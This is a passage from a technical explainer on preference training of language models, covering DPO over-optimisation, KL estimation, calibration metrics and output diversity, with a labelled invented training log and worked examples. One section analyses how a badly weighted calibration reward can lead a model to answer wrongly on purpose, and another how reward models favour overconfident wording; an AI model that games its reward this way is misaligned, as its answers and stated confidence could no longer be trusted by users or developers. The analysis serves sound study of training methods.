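In both DPO and IPO, a positive gap doesn't mean that the model now favours the preferred response. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −150 and the rejected one −120, and training changes these to −145 and −135. Then Δ = 20, and at β = 0.1 the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13, but the preferred response is still about 22,000 times less likely than the rejected one.

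*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measures this with ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Most of the preference-trained models it tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common datasets. On one validation set, four such models ranked only 40–42% of pairs correctly, or 53–54% after dividing log-probabilities by length. With perfect optimisation on true preference shares, their median accuracies across a range of β would have been 93–99% without dividing by length and 73–98% with it.

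If the reference model favours the rejected response by c nats, the ranking flips only once the loss on that pair falls below −log σ(βc). In the example above, c = 30, so the loss must fall below 0.049. When the researchers trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time validation loss was lowest.

The paper does not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and length accounts for some of the low scores. Its training runs also show that ranking accuracy and test loss can be misleading. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was close to the reference, but win rate later declined even though ranking accuracy kept rising and test loss kept falling. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found no clear relationship between preference accuracy and win rate among models of the same size.

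### An invented training log

The numbers in this log are made up to illustrate a DPO run with β = 0.1 and 100-token responses. The loss is for a pair with the average margin.

| | Start | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred log-probability | −120 | −116 | −123 | −150 |
| Rejected log-probability | −125 | −131 | −148 | −195 |
| Margin βΔ | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
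| Loss | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Preference accuracy | – | 68% | 74% | 77% |
| Entropy per token (nats) | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| KL per response (nats) | 0 | 6 | 18 | 55 |
| Win rate against the starting model | 50% | 61% | 58% | 44% |
| Distinct answers in 16 samples | 12 | 12 | 8 | 2 |

Margin, loss and accuracy improve at every checkpoint. But between the last two checkpoints, the log-probability of the preferred responses falls by 27 nats, and the margin doubles only because that of the rejected responses falls by 47. The probability must have moved to responses outside the pairs, and the falling entropy indicates that it went to only a few of them.

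The KL estimate helps to show what kind of text gained probability. At checkpoint 3, the entropy of a whole response is 100 × 0.40 = 40 nats, so the trained model assigns its own samples an average log-probability of −40. Since the KL is 55, the reference model assigns those samples −95 on average, compared with −110 for its own samples. The trained model has therefore concentrated on text that was already fairly likely before training, which is what the squeezing effect would produce.

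A developer would return to checkpoint 1 and read samples from checkpoint 3 to see which answers the model repeats. If entropy had risen while the preferred responses lost probability, the model would be spreading its output more widely, and the samples might be incoherent. If entropy had fallen while the preferred responses gained probability, the more likely cause would be an overly concentrated target distribution, and a larger β might help.

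### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained a second reward model on its labels. They measured how the gold score changed as they optimised against the second model, and found that optimising too hard could lower the gold score. Researchers call this decline over-optimisation.

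DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same hump-shaped curve. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. With a weak penalty, most runs of the largest model did best after about 25% of one epoch, then got worse as KL grew. There were only four intermediate checkpoints, so the 25% figure is approximate.

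The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model and began to decline almost immediately. IPO reached lower KL than DPO or SLiC at the same β, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. Penalising length did not remove the problem.

They fitted win rates with the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for rewards:

quality = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL

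The constants a and b are fitted to the runs, and the curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is twice b, the peak is at d = 2.7, or a KL of 7.4 nats. The formula fitted better than a quadratic in KL but only about as well as a quadratic in d, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for the curve's exact shape. Because a and b change with the set-up, other developers can't take a KL limit from this curve.

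Later work found the same rise and fall in newer models. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on summaries for two epochs. At β = 0.01, DPO's performance peaked after 30–40% of the data, and adding a supervised term didn't prevent the decline. Their method gives a pair of responses less weight as the responses become less likely than they were under the reference model. This gradually stops training, and KL levelled off at about 30 nats (d ≈ 5.5).

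Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, saw the decline in every model they tested, from 7 to 34 billion parameters. The win rate rose for the first few epochs, then dropped. The checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss was not the best one available. To avoid the decline, they trained two or three models on separate parts of the data and favoured outputs to which all of them assigned high probability. Win rates then levelled off instead of falling, but generating each response required running several models.

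### Entropy as a warning

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) looked for signals that quality was about to fall. They trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters for one epoch, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, and recorded metrics every 50 steps. They used a reward model to compare the models' answers with those of other chatbots.

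Models usually performed best when they assigned moderate log-probabilities to the preferred responses. Higher log-probabilities were associated with better recall of facts in two question-answering tests. Slightly lower ones were associated with more varied output and better answers to new prompts, but quality dropped when they fell too far.

For DPO and IPO, the useful signal was entropy over the ten most likely next tokens. It rose early in training and then began to fall, often at about the same point as quality did. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, so it could not be used as a warning. The total probability of the ten most likely tokens shrank, and outputs became more random. Developers should therefore plot both entropy and total probability.

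The variety of phrases across prompts kept increasing even after DPO and IPO models had started to get worse. Counting distinct phrases would have missed the problem, which is one reason to also compare several answers to the same prompt. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping when entropy falls below a threshold but don't give a number. The turning point is easier to use than a fixed threshold because normal entropy varies with the task.

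### Estimating KL from samples

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate KL from responses sampled from the current model. The simplest estimate is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over the samples. This estimate is unbiased, but Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that it has high variance and can be negative, although true KL never is.

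A popular alternative, due to John Schulman, computes r − 1 − log r for each sample, where r = π_ref(y)/π(y). This is never negative, and its average is correct when the two models can produce the same responses. But r can be enormous when the model produces a response that is much more likely under the reference model. A single response with log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = −10 has r ≈ 22,000 and would add about 22 nats to an average over 1,000 samples. Amini and colleagues found that the variance of this estimator can be unbounded.

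They recommend a method called Rao–Blackwellisation. At each position in a sampled response, it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions, and then adds these up. Suppose the trained model gives two possible tokens 90% and 10%, and the reference model gives each 50%:

| Token sampled | Simple estimate | Schulman's estimate | Exact KL at this position |
|---|---|---|---|
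| first (90% of the time) | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| second (10% of the time) | −1.61 | 2.39 | 0.37 |
| average | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Schulman's estimate is no steadier here than the simple one. The exact calculation removes the noise from sampling this token, but the result for a full response still depends on which earlier tokens the model sampled. Amini and colleagues prove that the exact calculation's variance is never higher than the simple estimate's.

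All these estimates need fresh, untruncated samples at temperature 1. Log-ratios on the dataset's preferred responses don't measure the same thing, and sampling only from the most likely tokens changes the distribution. KL is summed over tokens, so if responses get shorter, KL per token can rise without the total rising. A low KL doesn't rule out collapse either, because narrowing four equally likely kinds of answer to one adds only log 4, or about 1.4 nats.

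In reinforcement learning, an estimator that reports KL correctly can still produce a faulty penalty. When the model changes, the estimate for each sample changes, and so does the chance of drawing that sample. Putting the estimator in the loss accounts only for the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward accounts only for the second. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics with each combination:

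| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | correct gradient, stable training | zero gradient on average, some unstable runs |
| Schulman's | biased gradient, accuracy collapsed | biased gradient, stable training |

Of the two stable versions, the simple estimator in the reward gave better results on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

Software errors can be just as hard to see. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in TRL, a widely used training library, that replaced per-token ratios with a sequence average in a KL correction. The loss fell normally even though the gradients were wrong. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published specification.

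### Choosing when to stop

The evidence is strongest against stopping at the lowest evaluation loss. Several studies also support saving checkpoints well before the end of the first epoch, especially with a small β or a small model. They don't support a fixed stopping point, since quality peaked after a quarter of an epoch in some runs and after more than one epoch in others. It is a convention to train for one epoch at β = 0.05, which Nguyen and colleagues call a standard configuration for chat.

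Results from two model sizes and two datasets support the entropy turning point, though both models came from one developer. Requiring preferred responses to stay more likely than under the reference model worked for the customer-service agents, but it would reject some of the best summarisation checkpoints. I know of no tested universal cutoff for the margin, preference accuracy or KL.

The decision to stop therefore rests mainly on sampling. A developer can set a minimum acceptable variety for the intended use and keep the best-rated checkpoint that meets it. Entropy and KL can help decide when to sample more often. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a lead of one or two points may be due to chance. Picking the best of many checkpoints also tends to select one that scored well by chance, so the chosen model needs a final test on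 new prompts.

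## Testing whether the model's probabilities are calibrated

To test how often the model is right when it gives an answer a probability of 90%, a developer needs questions with known answers and the model's confidence in each answer it gives. The measurements from a training run don't show this.

### Reading the model's confidence

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case. The developer asks for a single letter and reads the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D as its next token. Some probability always goes to other tokens, so the developer divides by the total for the valid options:

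confidence in A = π(A | x) / [π(A | x) + π(B | x) + π(C | x) + π(D | x)]

If the four probabilities are 0.54, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.09, they sum to 0.90. Dividing each by this sum normalises them to 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, so the model's answer is A with a confidence of 60%.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on yes/no questions about a passage. With raw probabilities, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only 46% of the time, which is worse than chance. Normalising the probabilities raised this to 79%, but it made almost no difference for GLM-4 9B.

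Open questions need a different approach, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model that is confident the capital of France is Paris may split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and longer sentences. Xie and colleagues let the model answer, ask it whether the answer is correct, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. If "Yes" gets 0.72 and "No" gets 0.08, the confidence is 0.72/0.80 = 90%. The test requires one extra token, but it may inflate the model's confidence. According to work cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when a user supplies the same answer.

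Sampling can measure a model's confidence without the follow-up question. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, draw 50 responses to each question, group those that mean the same thing, and take the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses give "Paris" as the answer, the confidence is 70%. This measures the model's actual behaviour but requires generating 50 responses per question instead of one.

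### Three measures and what they miss

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), a developer sorts the answers into groups by confidence, often ten, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 55% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

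ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally, and the two can cancel out within a group. If a model is 80% confident in every answer but gets all the geography questions and only 60% of the medical ones right, its ECE on an even mix of the two is zero. Small groups also add noise. With 40 answers, an accuracy of 55% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the 5-point gap in the example could be chance. Because every gap counts as positive, this noise tends to raise ECE.

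The Brier score avoids groups. It is the average of (c − z)², where c is the confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For answers with a true probability p of being right, its expected value is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The second part is zero when the confidence is exactly right. The first part depends on how predictable the outcomes are, so Brier scores from tests of different difficulty are hard to compare. A perfectly calibrated model scores about 0.05 if it is right 95% of the time and always reports 95%, but 0.22 if it is right 67% of the time and always reports 67%.

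AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can't show whether a model is overconfident overall.

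The three measures come apart when the model in the example keeps its answers but reports different confidences:

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for 60 answers, 60% for 40 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 75% for 60 answers, 55% for 40 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 67% for all 100 answers | 0 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The last row has perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the first, yet it gives a user no way to pick out the doubtful answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in practice. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, a model had an ECE of only 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.59. It was right 83% of the time, and most of its stated confidences were near 83% whether or not the answer was right.

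### Before and after post-training

The best-known measurement is in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI grouped the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to every option on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and compared them with how often the options were correct. The two matched closely for the pretrained model but much less well after post-training. The comparison covers the whole of post-training, so it can't separate the effect of preference optimisation from that of SFT.

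*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports milder miscalibration on US medical licensing questions. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because it covers only one group of answers at the top of the probability scale, where an accurate model has little room to be overconfident.

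The pattern recurs in open models. *DiCal* (2026) shows that the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B is well calibrated on MMLU and that several post-trained versions of it are markedly overconfident. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, measured four aligned models before trying to repair them. (Xiao, Hou and colleagues are a different team from the Xiao and colleagues who described preference collapse in 2024, though the lead author is the same.)

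| Model | Alignment method given | ECE, mixed exam questions | Accuracy | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | RLHF | 0.142 | 43% | 0.085 | 52% |
| OLMo 2 7B | DPO | 0.156 | 62% | 0.133 | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | DPO | 0.195 | 62% | 0.121 | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 0.201 | 63% | 0.132 | 76% |

The mixed questions come from MMLU and two other collections, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. The Tulu model was overconfident on the mixed questions, with an average confidence of about 82% and an accuracy of 62%.

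These figures don't show how common the problem is, because Xiao, Hou and colleagues chose the models for their poor calibration. They left out the official Llama 3.1 8B partly because it did reasonably well in their tests. Vicuna's developers describe it as a model with supervised fine-tuning on ChatGPT conversations. If that is right, its ECE of 0.142 can't result from preference training on Vicuna itself.

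They argue that preference collapse spreads from the training pairs to unseen pairs and then to the options A to D, so the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not it is correct. This could leave accuracy unchanged. If training cubed the odds between the options in the first example, 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% would become about 96%, 4%, 0.4% and 0.4%, but the model would still choose A.

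The explanation fits the arithmetic of a small β, but the experiments don't rule out other causes. They show that the models are overconfident and that calibration-aware fine-tuning and temperature scaling reduce calibration error. Even without the preference pairs, a model could become overconfident on exam questions through, for example, SFT on question formats with a single confident answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of DPO, because the DPO model they tested started from an SFT model that had not yet been through preference training. They compared the original Mistral 7B, a version with SFT, and a version with the same SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models.

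Nakkiran and colleagues' theory explains why the two earlier stages, pretraining and SFT, give better calibration. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions and right on 60% of them. If each answer is scored only as right or wrong, the model's average cross-entropy loss is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pretraining and SFT minimise this kind of loss, so a model that could easily make the correction should already have made it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such correction would reduce its loss. Applying this result to real models requires assuming that training finds all the easy improvements, an assumption they support with experiments. DPO minimises a different loss, so the theory doesn't imply that a model trained with it will be calibrated or that it will be miscalibrated.

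### SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO on the same questions

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately with SFT, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. Each run lasted 1,600 steps and used 35,000 examples from the benchmarks' training sets. In four of the seven test tasks, the model chooses among fixed options. The other three are grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia with and without supporting documents, and for these the confidence comes from the Yes/No question.

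| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

DPO improved calibration as measured by ECE, but AUROC fell. Xie and colleagues attribute the ECE improvement to the rise in accuracy, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy even if its confidence doesn't change. They see the lower AUROC as evidence that confidence had become a worse guide to correctness.

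The results for single tasks complicate both points. More than a third of the fall in ECE came from the two trivia tasks, where accuracy went down slightly. On those tasks the starting model's confidence was almost all-or-nothing, jumping to nearly 100% for groups of answers that were right only a third of the time. After DPO, the jump came closer to the point where half the answers were right, a shift Xie and colleagues also noticed. This is a real improvement, but the confidence was still far too extreme.

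Nearly all of the fall in AUROC came from GSM8K, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. Averaged over the other six tasks, it was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after. In the GSM8K pairs, the rejected response was always an empty string. Such pairs train the model to prefer a correct solution to an empty response, but they contain no wrong solution to learn from. That may be why AUROC fell there, but it can't be the full explanation, because the trivia pairs also used empty strings, and on trivia without documents AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.851.

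The starting model limits what the experiment can show about DPO. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through GRPO, and its probabilities were extreme before DPO began. On the yes/no reading questions, average confidence rounded to 100% in nine of the ten confidence groups, but accuracy in those groups ranged from 65% to nearly 100%. DPO used this model as its reference, so training started from an overconfident model and penalised moving away from it. The Mistral comparison suggests that a test starting from a fresh SFT model could give a different result.

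The pairs also came from questions with known answers, so the experiment tests the DPO loss rather than the effect of human preferences. Even so, it shows why the choice of loss matters. If a model can't tell apart a set of yes/no questions, and the answer to 60% of them is "Yes", SFT loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 60%. DPO loss with β = 0.05, the value in this experiment, is lowest at a log-ratio gap of log(0.6/0.4)/0.05, or 8.1 nats. If the reference model gave the two answers equal probability, this gap raises the probability of "Yes" to 99.97%. GRPO also rewards certainty, because always answering "Yes" is right 60% of the time, while answering "Yes" at random in 60% of cases is right only 52% of the time.

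In the least confident tenth of answers to the yes/no reading questions, the SFT and DPO models were each right 58% of the time. The SFT model's average confidence in those answers was 61%, and the DPO model's was 97%.

All three methods used the same kinds of question for training as for testing, including the Yes/No questions about the model's own answers. The ECE of 0.034 after SFT therefore applies to familiar tasks. Xie and colleagues don't report how well the calibration carries over to other tasks.

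This difference matters for a system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of trivia questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had confidence between those two values. With the SFT model, the share rose from under 2% to 84%, so an operator could use the threshold to control how often the system searches.

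### Confidence stated in words

Many users can't see token probabilities, but anyone can ask a model how sure it is. The model writes a number or a phrase, which preference training can change just as it changes any other text.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour responses that state high confidence. They took responses from RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which one response is known to be better, and added a confidence score to each. When they gave a reward model two copies of the same response, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3, it consistently gave the confident copy a higher reward, whether the response was good or bad. A DPO-trained model had the same bias when they used its log-ratios as rewards. Reinforcement learning with such a reward encourages the language model to state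 high confidence in everything.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the stated confidences of preference-trained models clustered at the top of the scale, while those of SFT models were more spread out. Leng and colleagues write that models were less well calibrated after standard RLHF than after SFT, but their ECE results are mixed. They trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, and tested six datasets with and without written reasoning. For Llama 3 8B, ECE was lower after PPO in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Mistral 7B's ECE rose slightly on five of the six datasets without written reasoning. A DPO version of Mistral had lower ECE than the SFT version in six comparisons and higher ECE in the other six.

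Accuracy explains part of the change in ECE. With written reasoning, PPO raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 55% to 74%, and ECE fell by almost the same amount, from 0.44 to 0.26, while stated confidence hardly changed. That confidence was already far too high before preference training. When the SFT model answered GSM8K problems directly, it got 12% right and had an ECE of 0.86, close to the worst possible at that accuracy.

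Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. In the first, they continue training the reward model on copies of each pair with high and low scores attached, so that it learns to prefer high confidence on the better response and low confidence on the worse one. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during PPO:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the response without its confidence score, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If the average is 1.0, a response with a reward of 1.5 gets an adjusted reward of 1.9 if it states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 20%. A response with a reward of 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90% and 0.8 at 20%.

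For Llama 3 8B answering CommonsenseQA questions directly, ECE fell from 0.173 with ordinary PPO to 0.121 with the first correction and 0.046 with the second. Accuracy stayed at about 77% and AUROC stayed between 0.55 and 0.59, so the model's stated confidence was lower on average but still a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

The form of the second correction may be part of the cause. The adjusted reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so whenever the model can expect an above-average reward, it maximises the adjusted reward by stating 100%. The formula does not favour stating 70% for answers that are right 70% of the time. Neither correction checks responses against known correct answers. Each treats the better-liked or higher-scoring response as correct, so it works only to the extent that preferences track the truth.

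The researchers also added the first correction's terms to the DPO loss. This reduced the Mistral model's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.177 to 0.051. Ordinary DPO on the same additional pairs reduced it to 0.116, so about half the improvement came from the data. Ranking improved most clearly on GSM8K with written reasoning, where AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72.

Stated confidence tracks accuracy better than token probabilities for some models and measures, but not for others. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was often better calibrated than token probabilities for several chat models trained with human feedback. Token probabilities seem to be better for ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct. On CommonsenseQA, the five open models that Xie and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.85 with normalised probabilities,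 while the SFT and PPO models in Leng and colleagues' experiments reached only 0.56 to 0.63 with stated scores. The two groups of models differ in age and ability, so this is weak evidence. Both results make sense if preference training pushes probabilities to extremes while mostly preserving their order, and stated scores take only a few values, producing many ties.

### Models that reason before answering

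Token probabilities are harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning first. Suppose it solves a problem three times and answers 12, 12 and 15. Each time, the final number may have a probability of 99%, because it follows from the reasoning before it. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) makes the general point that token probabilities measure how likely the text is, not how likely the answer is to be correct. Sampling whole solutions and counting the answers would give 12 a confidence of about 67%.

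Even that share can unexpectedly understate how likely an answer is to be right. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the alternatives. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on harder problems. The theory fits this result, because a model can correct its confidence during pretraining only if it can predict its own answer before it starts writing, and reasoning is most useful when the model can't make that prediction.

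Most 2026 work on reasoning models therefore uses stated confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from three such models, including Qwen3-8B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers got high numbers as well. They then trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with different rewards and tested it on 16 benchmarks:

| Training | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Other tasks, ECE | Other tasks, AUROC |
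|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 59% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for correct answers | 64% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 65% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Rewarding only correct answers improved the model slightly on mathematics but made it more overconfident elsewhere. These rewards come from checking answers, not from human preferences, so overconfidence doesn't depend on raters who like a confident tone. The released model had already been post-trained, which limits this comparison in the same way as the one with Qwen3-4B.

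The last row uses a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = z − (c − z)²

The reward is 0.99 for a right answer at 90% confidence, -0.81 for a wrong answer at 90%, and -0.04 for a wrong answer at 20%. Unlike the linear adjustment in PPO, this reward is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

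If the Brier penalty is too large relative to the correctness reward, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that some combined rewards encourage this, because the model can then be certain that its answer is wrong. With the RLCR reward, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3² = 0.09 on average, and a deliberately wrong one at zero confidence scores 0. If the Brier penalty counted double, the honest answer would average −0.12 and the deliberately wrong one would still score 0.

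RLCR also leaves the model's stated confidence clustered on a few values. After training, three values accounted for about two-thirds of its responses on mathematics. Wang, Luo and colleagues attribute this to how reinforcement learning works. The push on any one confidence value equals its current probability times the difference between its expected reward and the average reward. For a value that appears in 1% of responses, the push is only a hundredth of that difference, however good the value would be, so the model has few chances to learn when to use it. Moving from an easier mathematics test to a harder one reduced the model's accuracy by 39% but its average confidence by only 10%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports the same clustering, with right and wrong answers sharing the same few values.

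Their remedy is to run SFT before the reinforcement learning, on responses whose stated confidence is spread evenly over the whole scale. This lowered ECE after RLCR from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other tasks, and slightly raised accuracy on both.

Another result suggests that models often have information about their own uncertainty before any calibration training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence after it had finished reasoning. Most of its errors then came with low confidence, and its accuracy did not fall. The paper concludes from the model's internal activations that the pretrained model already had this information, and that training made the stated number reflect it better. A single number after the answer may still combine different kinds of doubt. *CALIBER* (2026) asks for one estimate before the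 reasoning and another after it, since a problem can look hard at first and turn out to have a solution the model can check.

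## Testing whether outputs have collapsed, and at which stage

To test for mode collapse, a developer draws many responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. Repeating this on the base model and on the checkpoint from each training stage shows which stage made the responses less varied. Calibration tests can't reveal that a model gives everyone the same answer, because they compare one answer at a time with the truth.

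### Comparing many responses to one prompt

All models in a comparison need the same sampling settings, because the settings alone can change the result. A temperature T raises every next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.6, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 73%, 23% and 4%. Some studies also use nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to cover, say, 95% of the probability.

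The number of samples limits what the test can find. If a model gives a certain kind of answer 5% of the time, that kind has a 56% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples and a 92% chance in 50.

Two responses can differ in their wording, their meaning or their claims, and a model can lose one kind of variety while keeping another. Karouzos and colleagues therefore use four measures in their study of Olmo 3:

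| What it measures | How | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | counts distinct word sequences, relative to the number expected by chance in a text of that length | higher means more varied |
| Meaning | average distance between the responses' embeddings | 0 for the same meaning, 1 for unrelated texts |
| Logical disagreement | a classifier judges whether responses imply or contradict each other | 0 if they imply each other, 1 if neutral, above 1 if they mostly contradict |
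| Effective number of distinct outputs | the Vendi score, computed from the same embeddings | from 1 up to the number of samples |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score for logical disagreement is 1 minus the average of P(implies) − P(contradicts) over all pairs of responses, where a classifier estimates both probabilities. If one response says a tax should rise and another says it should fall, the classifier might give 0.05 and 0.75, for a score of 1.7. For two paraphrases, it might give 0.90 and 0.02, for a score of 0.12.

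Friedman and Dieng introduced the Vendi score in 2023. It starts from a table of similarities between all pairs of samples, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Dividing the table by the number of samples gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

Suppose a model writes four jokes, but two are copies of one joke and two are copies of another, unrelated one. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs, so the matrix is

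| | Joke A | Joke A | Joke B | Joke B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Joke A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Joke B | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Joke B | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Its eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The entropy is −2 × 0.5 × log 0.5 = log 2, so the score is 2, which matches the number of different jokes. Other sets of four give less tidy results:

| Four samples | Nonzero eigenvalues | Vendi score | Average distance |
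|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one joke | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two unrelated pairs of copies | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Three copies and one unrelated joke | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| Two pairs of copies, with similarity 0.8 between the pairs | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| Four unrelated jokes | 0.25 each | 4 | 1 |

The row with a similarity of 0.8 is the most realistic, because responses to the same prompt share a topic and have similar embeddings. At that similarity, two different jokes about coffee score well below 2. The score also isn't a count of clusters, since 16 responses that all differ slightly, with a distance of 0.12 between every pair, score 1.9.

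A Vendi score is therefore meaningful only when compared with another score from the same prompts, embedding model and number of samples. That other score can come from the reference model or from a group of people answering the same prompts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) says that a model has collapsed when its outputs are more alike than those of the distribution it should match. It finds that some models are too varied by that standard on some datasets.

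Researchers usually check diversity with automatic measures of wording and embeddings, but these can also miss patterns that a reader would notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* looks at how stories open and how their emotional tone develops. Both became more uniform even in models whose training was meant to preserve diversity.

### Counting only the good answers

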